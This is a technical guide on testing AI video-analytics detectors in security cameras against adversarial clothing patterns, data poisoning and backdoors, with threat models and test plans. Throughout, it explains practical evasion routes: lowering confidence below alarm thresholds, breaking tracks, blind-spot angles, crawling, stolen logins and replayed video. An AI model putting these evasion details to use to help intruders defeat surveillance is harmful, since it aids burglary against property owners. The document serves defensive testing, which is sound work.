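# Testing AI security cameras against adversarial patterns and poisoned training data

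## How a security camera's software decides to raise an alarm

Video analytics is software that examines the pictures from security cameras and reports what they contain, so that guards don't have to watch every screen. Many products rely on a detector, a neural network that marks objects in an image with a box, a class (such as "person" or "car") and a confidence score. Sydney Trains, which has more than 13,000 cameras, uses such software in its underground stations to find people who enter the tunnels. The software notifies the security team as soon as it finds someone, as iTnews reported in *Sydney Trains runs AI over CCTV footage to detect trespassers*.

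An attacker can make a detector fail in two ways. He can show the camera an adversarial pattern, a printed, worn, heated or projected design computed to cause the failure, or he can tamper with the images, labels or model files the vendor used to build the detector. To show where each attack enters the process, this section follows the image of an intruder climbing a fence at night from the camera's lens to the guard's screen.

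### From the lens to the detector

The lens projects the scene onto a sensor, which outputs a grid of brightness values many times a second. How much of that grid the man fills depends on his distance and on the lens. The September 2025 manual for Object Analytics, software from the camera maker Axis, sets the minimum height for a person at 4% of the image height and recommends at least 8% to reduce the risk of a miss. In an image 1,080 pixels high, that is 43 and 86 pixels. A pattern across his chest would take up perhaps a third of his height in pixels, so distance limits how much of the pattern's detail an attacker can show the camera, as well as what the detector can find.

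Image processing turns the raw values into a usable picture. It sets the exposure, reduces noise, evens out bright and dark areas and straightens lines that the lens has bent. These steps change colours and fine detail, including those of a printed pattern, and each camera model does them differently. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, a survey by Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), lists this variation between cameras among the gaps in the research.

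The camera then compresses the video before sending it anywhere, discarding detail that the eye hardly misses. Uncompressed video of 1920 by 1080 pixels at 30 frames a second amounts to about 1.5 gigabits per second, according to *Scaling Video Analytics on Constrained Edge Nodes* (2019), which is more than an ordinary gigabit network cable can carry. A detector inside the camera can work on frames before compression, while a detector on a server works on frames that have already lost detail. The same detector may therefore give the same person different scores in the two places, so a test of one arrangement does not show how the other will perform.

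A security camera's software can run on the camera, on a local server, in the cloud or across several of these. Axis runs its analytics on the camera itself. In *Real-World Community-in-the-Loop Smart Video Surveillance* (2023), researchers at a community college put the detector, the tracker and a model for unusual behaviour on a local server, with one chain of models for each camera, and used the cloud for the applications that people look at. The builders of a helmet-checking system, described in *Towards Edge-Cloud Architectures for Personal Protective Equipment Detection* (2023), tried sending the camera stream either to Amazon's cloud service Rekognition or to a server on the construction site. The local server kept delays shorter and the workers' data private. *Decentralized Smart Surveillance through Microservices Platform* (2019) outlines a mixed arrangement in which a unit near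 the camera detects and tracks, a nearby server decides whether an event is abnormal, and the cloud handles long-term analysis and tunes the algorithms. A buyer has to ask where each stage runs, because different companies may supply and update the stages.

### Boxes, scores and duplicates

For every frame it analyses, the detector outputs a list of candidate boxes, each with a class and a score between 0 and 1. The widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors produces the whole list in a single pass through the network, which makes it fast enough for live video. Only testing can show whether detections scored 0.8 are correct about eight times in ten.

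The system next discards every detection below the confidence threshold, and many attacks succeed at this step. The *Filters* page of Frigate, an open-source video recorder, describes a two-step version of the rule. With the page's example values, the recorder ignores any single detection that scores below 0.6, then compares the median score over a tracked object's frames with a second threshold of 0.85. An intruder whose scores are 0.88, 0.91 and 0.86 meets both thresholds. If something on his jacket lowers the scores to 0.72, 0.78 and 0.70, each detection still meets the first threshold, but the median of 0.72 is below the second, so the system drops him even though the detector found him in every frame. An attacker can therefore avoid an alarm without preventing detection, by lowering the score below the site's threshold.

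A detector often proposes several boxes around the same man, each shifted by a few pixels. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes all boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

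If two boxes are each 50 pixels wide and 100 high, and one is shifted 10 pixels to the side, they share 4,000 square pixels and together cover 6,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With a limit of 0.5, the software removes the box with the lower confidence score. If the shift is 30 pixels, they share 2,000 square pixels and cover 8,000, so the IoU is 0.25 and the software keeps both boxes, which is correct for two people side by side. But if a second intruder walks almost directly behind the first, the software can remove his box as a supposed duplicate. Newer DETR-type detectors mostly do without this step because their training matches each real object to one prediction.

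### Tracks, rules and the operator

A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one track with an identity number, and it can usually bridge a few frames in which the box is missing. Axis asks for at least two seconds of movement before its software can be expected to work well. At ten analysed frames a second, that is twenty chances to find the man. This is why Dela Cruz and colleagues warn against judging an attack frame by frame: a pattern that suppresses one detection may achieve little if the system picks up the same person again a moment later. (Some attacks aim at the tracker itself, for instance to make it swap identities.)

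So far the software has only described the scene. ONVIF, an industry body that publishes interface standards for network cameras, calls the data about the objects in view a "scene description" and has separate rules interpret it and trigger events. Typical rules in the Axis manual trigger an event when an object moves inside a marked area, crosses a line or stays too long. The software applies these rules to a single point on the object, which for a person is at the feet. If a low wall hides a person's feet, the software estimates where they are, and if the estimate falls outside the marked area, there is no alarm, however confident the detector was. A schedule can also switch the alarm off at certain hours.

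In the last step, the event reaches a person as an alarm. *Unified Physical Threat Monitoring System Aided by Virtual Building Simulation* (2022) describes a system that connected a video analysis server and a rule engine to the video management software XProtect. Alarms appeared on a desktop or a phone, where the user could acknowledge or reject them. Manufacturers often provide a way to test this step. The Axis software has a "Test alarm" button that generates an event as if the rule had fired. The button tests everything from the rule onwards but not the lens, detector or tracker, so a successful test alarm is no evidence that the system would notice an intruder.

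### Putting numbers on detection

Suppose ten people are in view and the detector draws ten boxes. A tester scores these against boxes that a human has drawn around each person. By a common convention, a detector's box is correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a hand-drawn box of the same class is at least 0.5, and each hand-drawn box can be matched only once. In this example, eight boxes pass and the other two fail because they surround a bush and a signpost.

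- Recall is the share of real people that the detector found: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct: 8 of 10, again 80%.

The figures agree only because the number of boxes happens to equal the number of people. The two people without a box could be intruders who set off no alarm, and the two wrong boxes could set off false alarms.

Precision and recall both change with the confidence threshold. Suppose the seven highest-scoring boxes are correct, the next two are the bush and the signpost, and the lowest-scoring box is correct. If the site raises its threshold to just below the seventh score, precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 70%. Average precision summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. The tester goes down the list by score and notes the precision at each correct box, which is 1.0 for each of the first seven and 0.8 for the tenth. The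 sum is 7.8, and dividing by the ten people present gives 0.78. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these results over the classes, so if vehicles reach 0.90 in the same test, the mAP is 0.84. Some benchmarks also average over stricter overlap requirements.

Researchers like mAP because it lets them compare detectors without choosing a threshold. But a customer's system runs at one threshold, and mAP doesn't show how well it works there. mAP also measures detection in single images rather than over a whole event. A detector that misses an intruder in half the frames may still raise the alarm, while one that misses him only during the three seconds when he crosses the line may not. The event-level detection rate, which is the share of real intrusions or test walks that raise an alarm, is closer to what a buyer wants.

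False alarms are most practically measured per camera per day. Precision on a test set is a poor guide to this rate. A camera running at ten frames a second produces 864,000 frames a day. If the detector draws one false box in every 100,000 frames, the error would probably never show up in a test set of a few thousand images, but it would occur almost nine times a day before the tracker and the rule filter any out.

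The number of false alarms a site can tolerate depends on its size. Many installations accept up to one per camera per day, according to *Guarding the Tracks in Montreal*, an older SecurityInfoWatch article about the city's metro. The metro had almost 300 cameras, so that rate would have meant a false alarm about every five minutes, and the operator knew that staff who lose confidence in a system may turn it off. Vendors now quote lower numbers. Intel, in a brief on a perimeter system from the firm Vaelsys, gives a median of 0.1 to 0.3 alarms per thermal camera per day. Even that rate, which comes from a vendor's own test, would produce 30 to 90 alarms a day at a site with 300 cameras.

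A short test is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, even if it produces no false alarms. In *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026), a paper on software that detects when someone covers or tampers with a camera, the full method produced no false alarms in 9.09 hours of recordings. With 95% confidence, that result rules out only rates above 0.33 per hour, or 7.9 per camera per day. By the same arithmetic, a vendor needs about three camera-days without a false alarm to support a claim of fewer than one per day.

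### How a detector learns, and why it can be misled

A detector learns what a person looks like from labelled images, not from a written description. Its developers collect the images, and annotators draw a box around each person and vehicle and name its class. The network starts with more or less arbitrary weights, the numbers that determine its output. For each training image it produces boxes, and a loss function measures how far these are from the annotators' boxes. The training algorithm calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce this loss, makes a small change and moves on to the next images. It goes through the whole collection many times. The developers then test the network on images they kept out of training, and ship it. Many save time by starting from a network that somebody else has already trained.

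The trained weights encode whatever image features tended to occur with the label "person". Some are features a human would pick, such as a head above shoulders, and others are cruder. Axis warns that its software can classify a small van coming out from behind a wall as a person, because the visible part is high and narrow. This error can happen without an attacker because the shape resembles a person closely enough and the software has no separate knowledge of vans and walls to correct the mistake.

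The regularities the detector learned mostly hold for pictures that resemble its training data. Training does not ensure sensible output on other pictures, because the loss function penalised mistakes only on the training images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the classification of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, mentions one possible explanation for why such errors are so easy to provoke, which is that image models may rely on features that do not match human perception. A guard sees a man in a loud shirt, but the shirt's colours and edges may change the features on which the detector's score depends. Someone with access to the model's weights can calculate which changes lower the score most, instead of waiting for an error to happen by chance.

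### Where the two families of attack enter

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the scene in front of the camera and leaves the model's weights as the vendor shipped them. In data poisoning, the attacker manipulates training images or labels so that the vendor's own training builds the fault into the weights. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two by when they happen, with evasion after deployment and poisoning during training. They also include attacks in which someone, such as a supplier further up the chain, alters the model's weights directly. Ordinary computer intrusion, such as breaking into the recorder and deleting the alarm, is neither evasion nor poisoning.

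| Stage | What it passes on | Where it usually runs | What an attack does there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens and sensor | Raw pixel values | Camera | **Evasion enters**, as a pattern on clothing or objects, light or heat |
| Image processing | A corrected picture | Camera | May weaken or recolour the pattern |
| Compression | A smaller video stream with less detail | Camera, if video leaves it | May remove fine parts of the pattern |
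| Detector | Candidate boxes, classes, scores | Camera, local server or cloud | **Poisoning enters**, through training data, the model file or an update; evasion takes effect |
| Threshold and non-maximum suppression | The remaining boxes, ideally one per object | With the detector | Lowered scores drop out; surplus boxes may get through |
| Tracker | Tracks with identity numbers | Camera or server | Gaps break a track, or identities switch |
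| Alarm rule | An event | Camera or server | No event, or a false one |
| Operator | A decision to respond | Control room | No alarm to act on, or too many |

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a trigger, such as an object held up to the camera. The attacker therefore has to influence both the model's training and what the camera sees.

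A buyer with a camera, a fence and some volunteers can test for evasion, because the attack happens in front of the lens. The same buyer can test a backdoored detector for weeks and get excellent results, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Axis, for example, advertises its analytics as pre-trained, and customers who buy pre-trained products normally have no access to the training images and labels. Evidence that a model hasn't been poisoned therefore has to come largely from the vendor, starting with provenance, the record of where each dataset and model file came from and who changed it.

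## Deciding which attackers the system must withstand

Testing a detector against every published attack could take a vendor years, and few buyers would have the resources to repeat the work. Vendors and buyers therefore need a threat model, a short written statement of which attackers the system must withstand and what those attackers want, know and can access. Each entry should lead either to a test or to a written reason for not testing.

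### Goal, knowledge and access

Most intruders want to keep an alarm from reaching the guard, and they can do this by going undetected or by being misclassified. If the site's rule ignores animals, a man whom the detector labels as a dog sets off no alarm, even if the detector draws a box around him in every frame. A tester who only checks for boxes would miss this, so the threat model should define failure as a missing alarm.

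Some attackers want to set off alarms rather than avoid detection. By causing false alarms night after night, they can wear the guards down until nobody responds. The test for this goal has to include the guards and measure how quickly they respond when a tester walks through the monitored area during a run of false alarms.

An attacker may also try to break a track. If an alarm rule waits until someone has stayed in an area for 30 seconds, it never triggers for a person whose track restarts every ten seconds. Tracks can also break by accident. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the research institute RAND, recounts that the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times in the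 last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each change erased her tracking history, so the software never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

An attacker's knowledge usually falls between two extremes. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, while a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. To measure how much the difference matters, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to sort tiny pictures into ten classes, which it did with 73% accuracy. They then attacked it with a method that calculates which small change to each pixel increases the network's error. Attackers without the weights had to compute their changes on a substitute model and rely on transfer, which is when an attack computed on one model also works against another.

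| What the attacker has | Network's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The weights (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

Keeping everything secret helped the defender by only ten percentage points. The figures don't carry over to cameras, because these attackers could alter every pixel digitally, which someone standing in front of a camera cannot do. The researchers also suspect that the black-box attacker's substitute model closely resembled the target because the pictures were so uniform. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on secrecy as the main defence.

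Secrecy is harder still for a camera on general sale, because an attacker can buy one. He may be able to extract the weights, which would make him a white-box attacker. Even without them, he can hold patterns up to the camera at home and see which ones stop the alarm. A vendor should therefore assume a black-box attacker with unlimited attempts, and also a white-box attacker unless an independent specialist has tried to extract the weights and failed.

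An attacker's access determines which attacks he can carry out. Someone on a public road can change only what he wears, carries or drives. A delivery driver on the site can also note the camera models, estimate distances and leave an object in view. A labelling contractor or a model supplier can do damage before anyone installs the camera. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services as parts of an AI supply chain that may each contain weaknesses.

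Insiders need a separate entry. *Artificial Intelligence and Protective Security*, from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, points out that people need access to AI tools throughout the tools' life, for development, configuration and maintenance. An employee with the right login can raise the confidence threshold or redraw the area where the rule applies without knowing anything about neural networks. The buyer should also ask whether the supplier trains its models on customers' video, a question on the security consultant Hurst's list for buyers in *When cameras learn to think*. If it does, anyone who can stage a scene in front of a customer's camera may be able to get images into the training data.

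### Describing attacks in shared terms

A vendor and a buyer can use three public classifications to check that they mean the same attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines seven classes of attack on machine learning and links each to one or more of eight attacker goals, such as evading detection, embedding hidden behaviour or wasting resources, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*. Five of these classes fit the attacks on a security camera as follows.

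| Attack on a security camera | NCSC class | Nearest NIST category |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing a computed pattern at the fence | Model input manipulation | Evasion |
| Buying the camera to study its detector | Model characterisation | Preparation, which raises the attacker's knowledge |
| Mislabelling training images | Training data poisoning | Poisoning |
| Training a backdoor into a model before selling it | Malicious model training | Poisoning |
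| Altering the model file in an update | Model artifact manipulation | Poisoning, by direct change to the weights |

The other two classes are model inversion, which extracts information about the training data, and attacks on the hardware that runs the model. Model inversion is a privacy risk for the people in the training images, but it doesn't help an intruder evade detection.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so its headings can be used almost unchanged as the columns of a threat model. The March 2025 edition is numbered AI 100-2 E2025. NIST replaced the PDF with a corrected version that April and has since listed another error to fix in a future revision. The Australian guidance labels its supply-chain risks with NIST's codes, and a vendor can use the same codes in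 a test report.

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS separates tactics, the attacker's aims at each step, from techniques, the ways to achieve them. This suits attacks that take several steps. A burglar who wants to use an adversarial pattern has to identify the camera, get hold of a similar detector, compute the pattern, try it out and wear it. The defender may be able to interfere at each step.

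ATLAS changes quickly, so a threat model should record which version it used. Version 5.0.0 contained 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security firm Vectra AI, gives 84 techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.1.0 of November 2025 and mentions a version 5.4.0 from February 2026. Some of the additions concern AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, so a larger catalogue doesn't necessarily mean more danger to cameras. ATLAS now also grades the evidence behind each technique, which is more useful to a tester than the size of the catalogue. The grade "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Cunningham (2026) reports that MITRE has since added a filter for these grades.

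None of the three specifies which attacks a warehouse should test. The NCSC offers its *Machine learning principles* to help readers make informed decisions, and states that they are not a checklist or a way to grade a system.

### Do the attacks work outside the laboratory?

Before deciding how much to test for adversarial patterns, the buyer needs to know whether a real attacker could make one work. Zhang and colleagues tested printed patches, which are adversarial patterns confined to a small area, on a Jeep. They drove it around a remote property with bushes, buildings and open desert while a professional drone photographer filmed it with and without the patches from heights of up to 400 feet. They then ran the video through three detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead images. The test favored the attacker because the researchers computed the patches with full knowledge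 of the detectors.

When the researchers added the patches to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero on all three detectors. The printed patches were much less effective. At some heights they kept the detectors from placing a correct box around the Jeep, for instance by causing them to mark it as two objects, but above about 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the effect disappeared. The researchers estimate that an attacker might need patches the size of a football field to defeat surveillance from much farther away. They conclude that such attacks pose less risk to US military systems than academic work implies. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspect that the literature contains hand-picked successes.

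A fence camera is an easier target than the study's drone. The Jeep's driver could not choose the drone's height or angle, but a burglar knows where the camera hangs, can choose his route and may pass within a few metres of it. The study also did not measure false alarms, and two of its three detectors were not trained on desert scenes. None of the three had a class for Jeeps, and one often misclassified the vehicle as a building even without a patch. The results are good evidence that distance and angle can defeat a printed pattern, but weak evidence about how well a pattern would hide a person ten metres from a fixed camera.

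The study also calculates, reassuringly, that even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, a camera running at 30 frames a second would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next, when almost nothing has changed. A burglar also needs much less time than a convoy. If he is in view for five seconds and the software analyses ten frames a second, it has 50 chances to detect him. Even with independent errors, a patch that works in 99% of frames would leave a probability of at least one detection of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A tracker that requires a high median score over several frames could discard a single detection.

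Other researchers are less reassuring about how hard an attack is. When NIST announced an earlier edition of its taxonomy, it quoted co-author Alina Oprea, who said that most of these attacks are fairly easy to mount and require little knowledge of the system, and that a few dozen manipulated training images can be enough for poisoning. Zhang and colleagues considered collecting and labelling training data a major obstacle for an attacker without inside knowledge. Published weights remove much of that work, because an attacker can download a trained detector to use as his substitute, and cheaper computing lets him try more patterns. RAND's newer study, *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), argues that wider access to the technology strengthens non-state actors and that such attacks may favour the attacker over the defender. Its five scenarios concern military systems and critical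 infrastructure, so it can't establish what resources a burglar would need.

Computing an adversarial pattern probably costs less than it did in 2022, but making the pattern work at the right distance, in the right light and on moving cloth has not become easier to the same degree. A site with close, fixed cameras should test for this attack.

### Cheaper ways past the camera

Zhang and colleagues found that attackers often have easier and more effective options that involve no adversarial computation. In their clearest measurement, a speaker-recognition system's accuracy fell from 82% to 70% under a sophisticated adversarial attack, to 56% with plain static added, and to 32% with a lower sampling rate. These percentages don't apply to cameras, but a burglar also has a choice between adversarial attacks and simpler methods.

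| Route | What the attacker needs | What may give him away |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the lens | A bag or paint, and a way to reach the camera | The picture goes dark, which can trigger a tamper alarm |
| Disguise | A hood or a mask | The detector still finds a person, and an alarm follows |
| Crawling or hiding behind an object | Nothing | Any frame in which he is visible enough |
| Stolen credentials | A working login | Login records and changed settings |
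| Replacing the video stream | Access to the network between camera and recorder | Repeated scenes, wrong timestamps or a failed authentication check |
| Adversarial pattern | A similar detector, technical skill and time to rehearse | Possibly nothing that night, but the recording shows him |

Disguise is a weak substitute for an adversarial pattern because it hides a person's identity, while a perimeter alarm only detects whether someone is there. Crawling is a better substitute because a man who fills 8% of the image height when standing, the minimum Axis recommends, may fall below Axis's 4% limit on his hands and knees.

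Stolen credentials are the strongest alternative to adversarial patterns, since one login can disable every camera on a site. They have also become easier to find and use. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that criminals now run automated tools, originally built for legitimate security testing, that look for default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems. One security firm tracked such tools on 8,105 hosts. Cheap computing therefore helps ordinary hackers as well as pattern designers, and patterns have not obviously become more competitive with other attacks. An intruder who already controls the network has little reason to wear a pattern, because he can replace the video and deceive both the guard and the detector.

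An adversarial pattern is an attacker's best choice when the attacker can't get into the network and the site relies on the detector alone, with nobody watching the live picture. It also suits someone who must pass in plain view without touching anything or looking suspicious to bystanders, as long as the pattern isn't too conspicuous. A gang that plans to rob many sites with the same camera can spread the cost of developing the pattern, but it is usually not worth developing for a single burglary. It also loses most of its value where a fence sensor or a second camera at another angle covers the same ground.

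How often criminals have used adversarial patterns is unknown, and police records are unlikely to show it. A pattern that works triggers no alarm, and investigators who later see the intruder on the recording may blame an ordinary software failure. There is slightly more concrete evidence on poisoning. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that joint reporting has confirmed attacks on AI training data by hostile actors, and cites 2025 research in which about a quarter of organisations had been victims. That figure covers AI in general, not security cameras specifically. A threat model should record the likelihood of both attacks on cameras as unknown rather than low.

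### Worked example: a warehouse perimeter

Suppose a warehouse stores consumer electronics behind a fence with twelve fixed cameras. The detector runs on the cameras, and at night a remote guard sees video only after an alarm. The threat model has to cover the goods and also the assets that protect them, which are the alarm settings, the video link, the model file and the guard's willingness to respond.

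Zhang and colleagues recommend asking whether an attacker wants to interfere, what he could plausibly do to the system's output, what that would cost him, and what countermeasures would cost the defender. At this site, ordinary burglars rank first because their methods cost almost nothing. A thief with a login ranks second because he could silence all twelve cameras at once. A crew with a rehearsed adversarial pattern ranks third. The expense is hard to justify for one warehouse, but the site's reliance on the detector helps them. A supplier who plants a backdoor ranks last because he would risk his whole business for one load of electronics.

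| Rank | Attacker | Goal, knowledge and access | Required test | Provisional pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Burglar without technical help | Hide; knows nothing of the detector; comes from the public road | 59 night walks in dark clothing, some of them crawling; cover each lens once | Every walk raises an alarm, and every covered lens does so within 30 seconds |
| 2 | Thief with a stolen login, or an insider | Silence the alarms; knows the settings; can reach the recorder or cloud account | Try default and expired logins; change the threshold, schedule and marked area; replay old video on one camera's link | No login works; a second person is alerted to every change; the replay raises a fault within a minute |
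| 3 | Crew that has rehearsed on the same camera model | Hide with an adversarial pattern; black-box with unlimited attempts, or white-box; comes from the road | 29 walks in adversarial clothing where people pass closest to a camera, and 29 in a control condition | All 29 walks in adversarial clothing raise an alarm |
| 4 | Labelling contractor or model supplier | Plant a backdoor; can reach the data or model before delivery | Review provenance; compare the installed model file with the vendor's signed release | Every dataset and file has a named origin, and the files match |

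In the control condition, people repeat the same walks wearing ordinary clothing or a random pattern. If the system misses them too, the adversarial pattern may not be the cause, and the vendor has a more basic problem to fix.

Detecting the intruder on all 59 independent walks supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that the system detects at least 95% of intruders. A system that detected only 95% would pass this test less than 5% of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. Passing 29 walks without a miss supports a claim of 90%, which the buyer might accept for a rarer attack. Even a system that detects 99% of intruders has about a 45% chance of missing at least one in 59 walks, so the two sides should agree beforehand on a longer test that allows a miss. A result of no more than one miss in 93 walks still supports the 95% claim.

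These marks are starting points, to be weighed against the value of the goods and the guard's response time before any release decision. Hurst notes that cameras in a retail stockroom, a school and a sensitive government site carry different risks even if the AI is similar. The vendor's ranking of attackers should also differ from the warehouse's. A backdoor that would not be worth using to steal one load of electronics could expose thousands of sites at once, so the model supplier ranks at the bottom for the warehouse but near the top for the vendor.

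## Measuring detection and false alarms without an attacker

A detector misses some people even when nobody is trying to fool it. A tester who doesn't know how often this happens can misread a trial with an adversarial pattern in either direction. Suppose the system misses 12 of 40 people who walk through the rain in patterned jackets. If it also misses 11 of 40 in plain jackets, the pattern did almost nothing, and a reported attack success rate of 30% would really measure the rain. If it misses only 1 of 40 in plain jackets, the pattern is a serious problem, but a vendor without that second figure could put all 12 misses down to the weather. Vendors should therefore measure ordinary misses and false alarms first, in every condition in which they later plan to test an attack. (The attack trials still need their own control condition, because light and weather change from night to night.)

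### The existing tests

The UK Home Office built a library of security footage called the Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS). *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) describes six scenarios: abandoned bags, parked vehicles, people using a doorway, people in a "sterile zone" between two security fences, people moving through a network of five cameras, and intruders filmed with thermal or infrared equipment.

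The sterile zone most resembles an ordinary perimeter. Each of its datasets has about 24 hours of footage in varied light and weather. Actors walk, run, crawl, roll or carry a ladder through the zone, and foxes, rabbits and insects on the camera can cause false alarms. Developers could obtain two of the three datasets. The Home Office kept the third for its own evaluations, so nobody could tune a product to it. A system had ten seconds to raise an alarm after an event began, and any further alarm counted as false.

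The score combines recall (r) with precision (p), both for alarms rather than boxes:

F1 = (α + 1) × r × p ÷ (r + α × p)

The "recall bias" α sets how much recall counts relative to precision. For the sterile zone, α is 0.65 if the system alerts a guard live and 75 if it only selects video for someone to watch later, when false alarms do less harm. Two invented products show the effect.

| Product | Recall | Precision | Score for live alerts | Score for recording |
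|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| B | 80% | 95% | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Product B misses four times as many intruders as product A but still scores better for live alerts. A buyer should therefore ask for the two figures used to calculate any combined score. Precision also depends on how many intrusions the testers staged. At a real site with one intruder a year and one false alarm a week, even a system that catches the intruder has a precision of about 2%.

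The Home Office did not publish its pass marks for i-LIDS. Distribution of the datasets ended on 30 November 2014, according to the Home Office's withdrawn guidance page, *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*. The page refers manufacturers to the testing firm BRE for commercial evaluations, so a vendor may still present an i-LIDS result, and the buyer should check its date. The footage is only 704 by 576 pixels, and the evaluators fed it to each system as an analogue signal. That bypasses the camera's lens, sensor and image processing, and a detector inside a modern camera usually has no input for such a signal.

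The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), which directed the i-LIDS work, is now the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). Its Catalogue of Security Equipment lists products that evaluators have tested against its standards, with the rating each achieved. One entry, in a copy from April 2024, is for version 5.0 of a sterile-zone system from Digital Barriers. That rating is weak evidence about version 5.1, because retraining a detector can change what it misses.

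The newest of the three is an international standard, IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026). Published in February 2026 as Part 6 of the IEC 62676 series on video surveillance, it covers the testing and grading of video analytics. It separates core capabilities, such as classifying objects, from complex ones, such as detecting loitering or a perimeter intrusion, and adds degrees of difficulty for conditions such as night, bad weather, a shaking camera or a partly hidden target. Its annexes include a set-up with an LED screen as the target, which allows testing without a video input, although a screen can't reproduce infrared reflections or the glare of a low sun. IEC does not certify products itself, so a buyer who reads "tested to IEC 62676-6" should ask which laboratory did the work and at what difficulty.

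None of these schemes appears to test for adversarial patterns or poisoned models. The i-LIDS actors crawl and roll, which tests stealth, but the user guide has no scenario with an adversarial pattern. The contents list of Part 6 includes no test for either attack. A good grade is useful evidence of baseline performance, but it doesn't show how a system would perform under either attack.

### Baseline runs at the site

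A sensible first test is the easiest case: one person in ordinary clothes walking upright, close to the camera, in dry daylight. The tester then worsens one condition at a time, in steps, until detection fails. Without the steps, a pass "in rain" could mean only that the camera detected someone in drizzle. No standard prescribes the levels below, and a site should adjust them to its own cameras and climate.

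| Condition | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (person's share of image height) | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| Angle to the camera | Facing it | Diagonal | Sideways |
| Posture | Upright | Crouching | Crawling or rolling |
| Clothing | Stands out from the background | Similar brightness | Similar brightness, with a hood and a loose coat |
| Crowding | Two people side by side | Partly overlapping | Others hide half the person |
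| Darkness | Dusk | Night with site lighting | Infrared lamp only |
| Rain | Light | Steady | Heavy, with drops on the lens |
| Glare | Light source just outside the picture | Inside the picture | Directly behind the person |
| Blur | 2 pixels | 4 pixels | 8 pixels |
| Compression (data rate) | The site's normal rate | Half | A quarter |
| Frame loss | 10% | 30% | 50% |

The tester can apply the last three to recordings, so that the same walk appears at every level and differences between walkers can't distort the comparison. Rain and darkness have to be filmed on real nights. Software can draw streaks over a daytime video, but real drops also cling to the lens and light up in the beam of the camera's infrared lamp.

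Frame loss needs a second test, because the pattern of the loss matters as much as the amount. At ten analysed frames a second, losing every other frame still leaves ten chances to detect someone in two seconds, while losing 20 frames in a row leaves none.

Compression can also degrade evidence after the event. CPNI's *CCTV for CNI Perimeter Security guidance* (2017) warns that some recorders compress older footage further without notice, and recommends checking recordings after a minute, an hour, a day, a week and a month. It also says that a human operator needs an intruder to fill at least 10% of the screen height. A person at 6%, which is above the Axis minimum, may therefore trigger a correct alarm that the guard dismisses because he can't make anyone out. The tester should therefore record the guard's decision as well as the alarm.

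Eleven conditions at three levels each make 177,147 combinations, too many to test them all. Once the single-condition runs show where detection weakens, the tester can choose a few combinations that an intruder at this site would plausibly use, such as crawling in the dark at the far end of the fence.

### Mapping blind spots

A person's position in the scene can affect detection as much as the weather. Jacob Shams of Ben-Gurion University presented this problem in a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON 32, *Securing CCTV Cameras Against Blind Spots* (2024). A later paper by Shams, Nassi and colleagues, *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025), reports the measurements. They filmed a person standing still for one minute at each of 72 combinations of distance (up to 10 metres), body angle and camera height (up to 2.4 metres). They did this in a laboratory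 and then in the morning, afternoon and at night, and calculated the detector's average confidence for each position.

Changing only the person's angle lowered the detector Faster R-CNN's average score from 1.0 to 0.55 in the most extreme case. Scores tended to fall when the person stood sideways, perhaps because the visible shape is narrower. With the camera at 1.8 metres and the person 10 metres away, YOLOv3's scores over the eight angles averaged 0.51 in the afternoon and 0.84 at night. Faster R-CNN, by contrast, was almost perfect in the afternoon and had its weak spots at night. One detector's weak spots are therefore a poor guide to another's, and a software update may change a detector's weak spots.

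The averages include only the boxes that the detector drew, so a person it found in just one frame out of ten, with a score of 0.9, would still average 0.9. A site test should avoid this flaw. The distances are also short for a perimeter.

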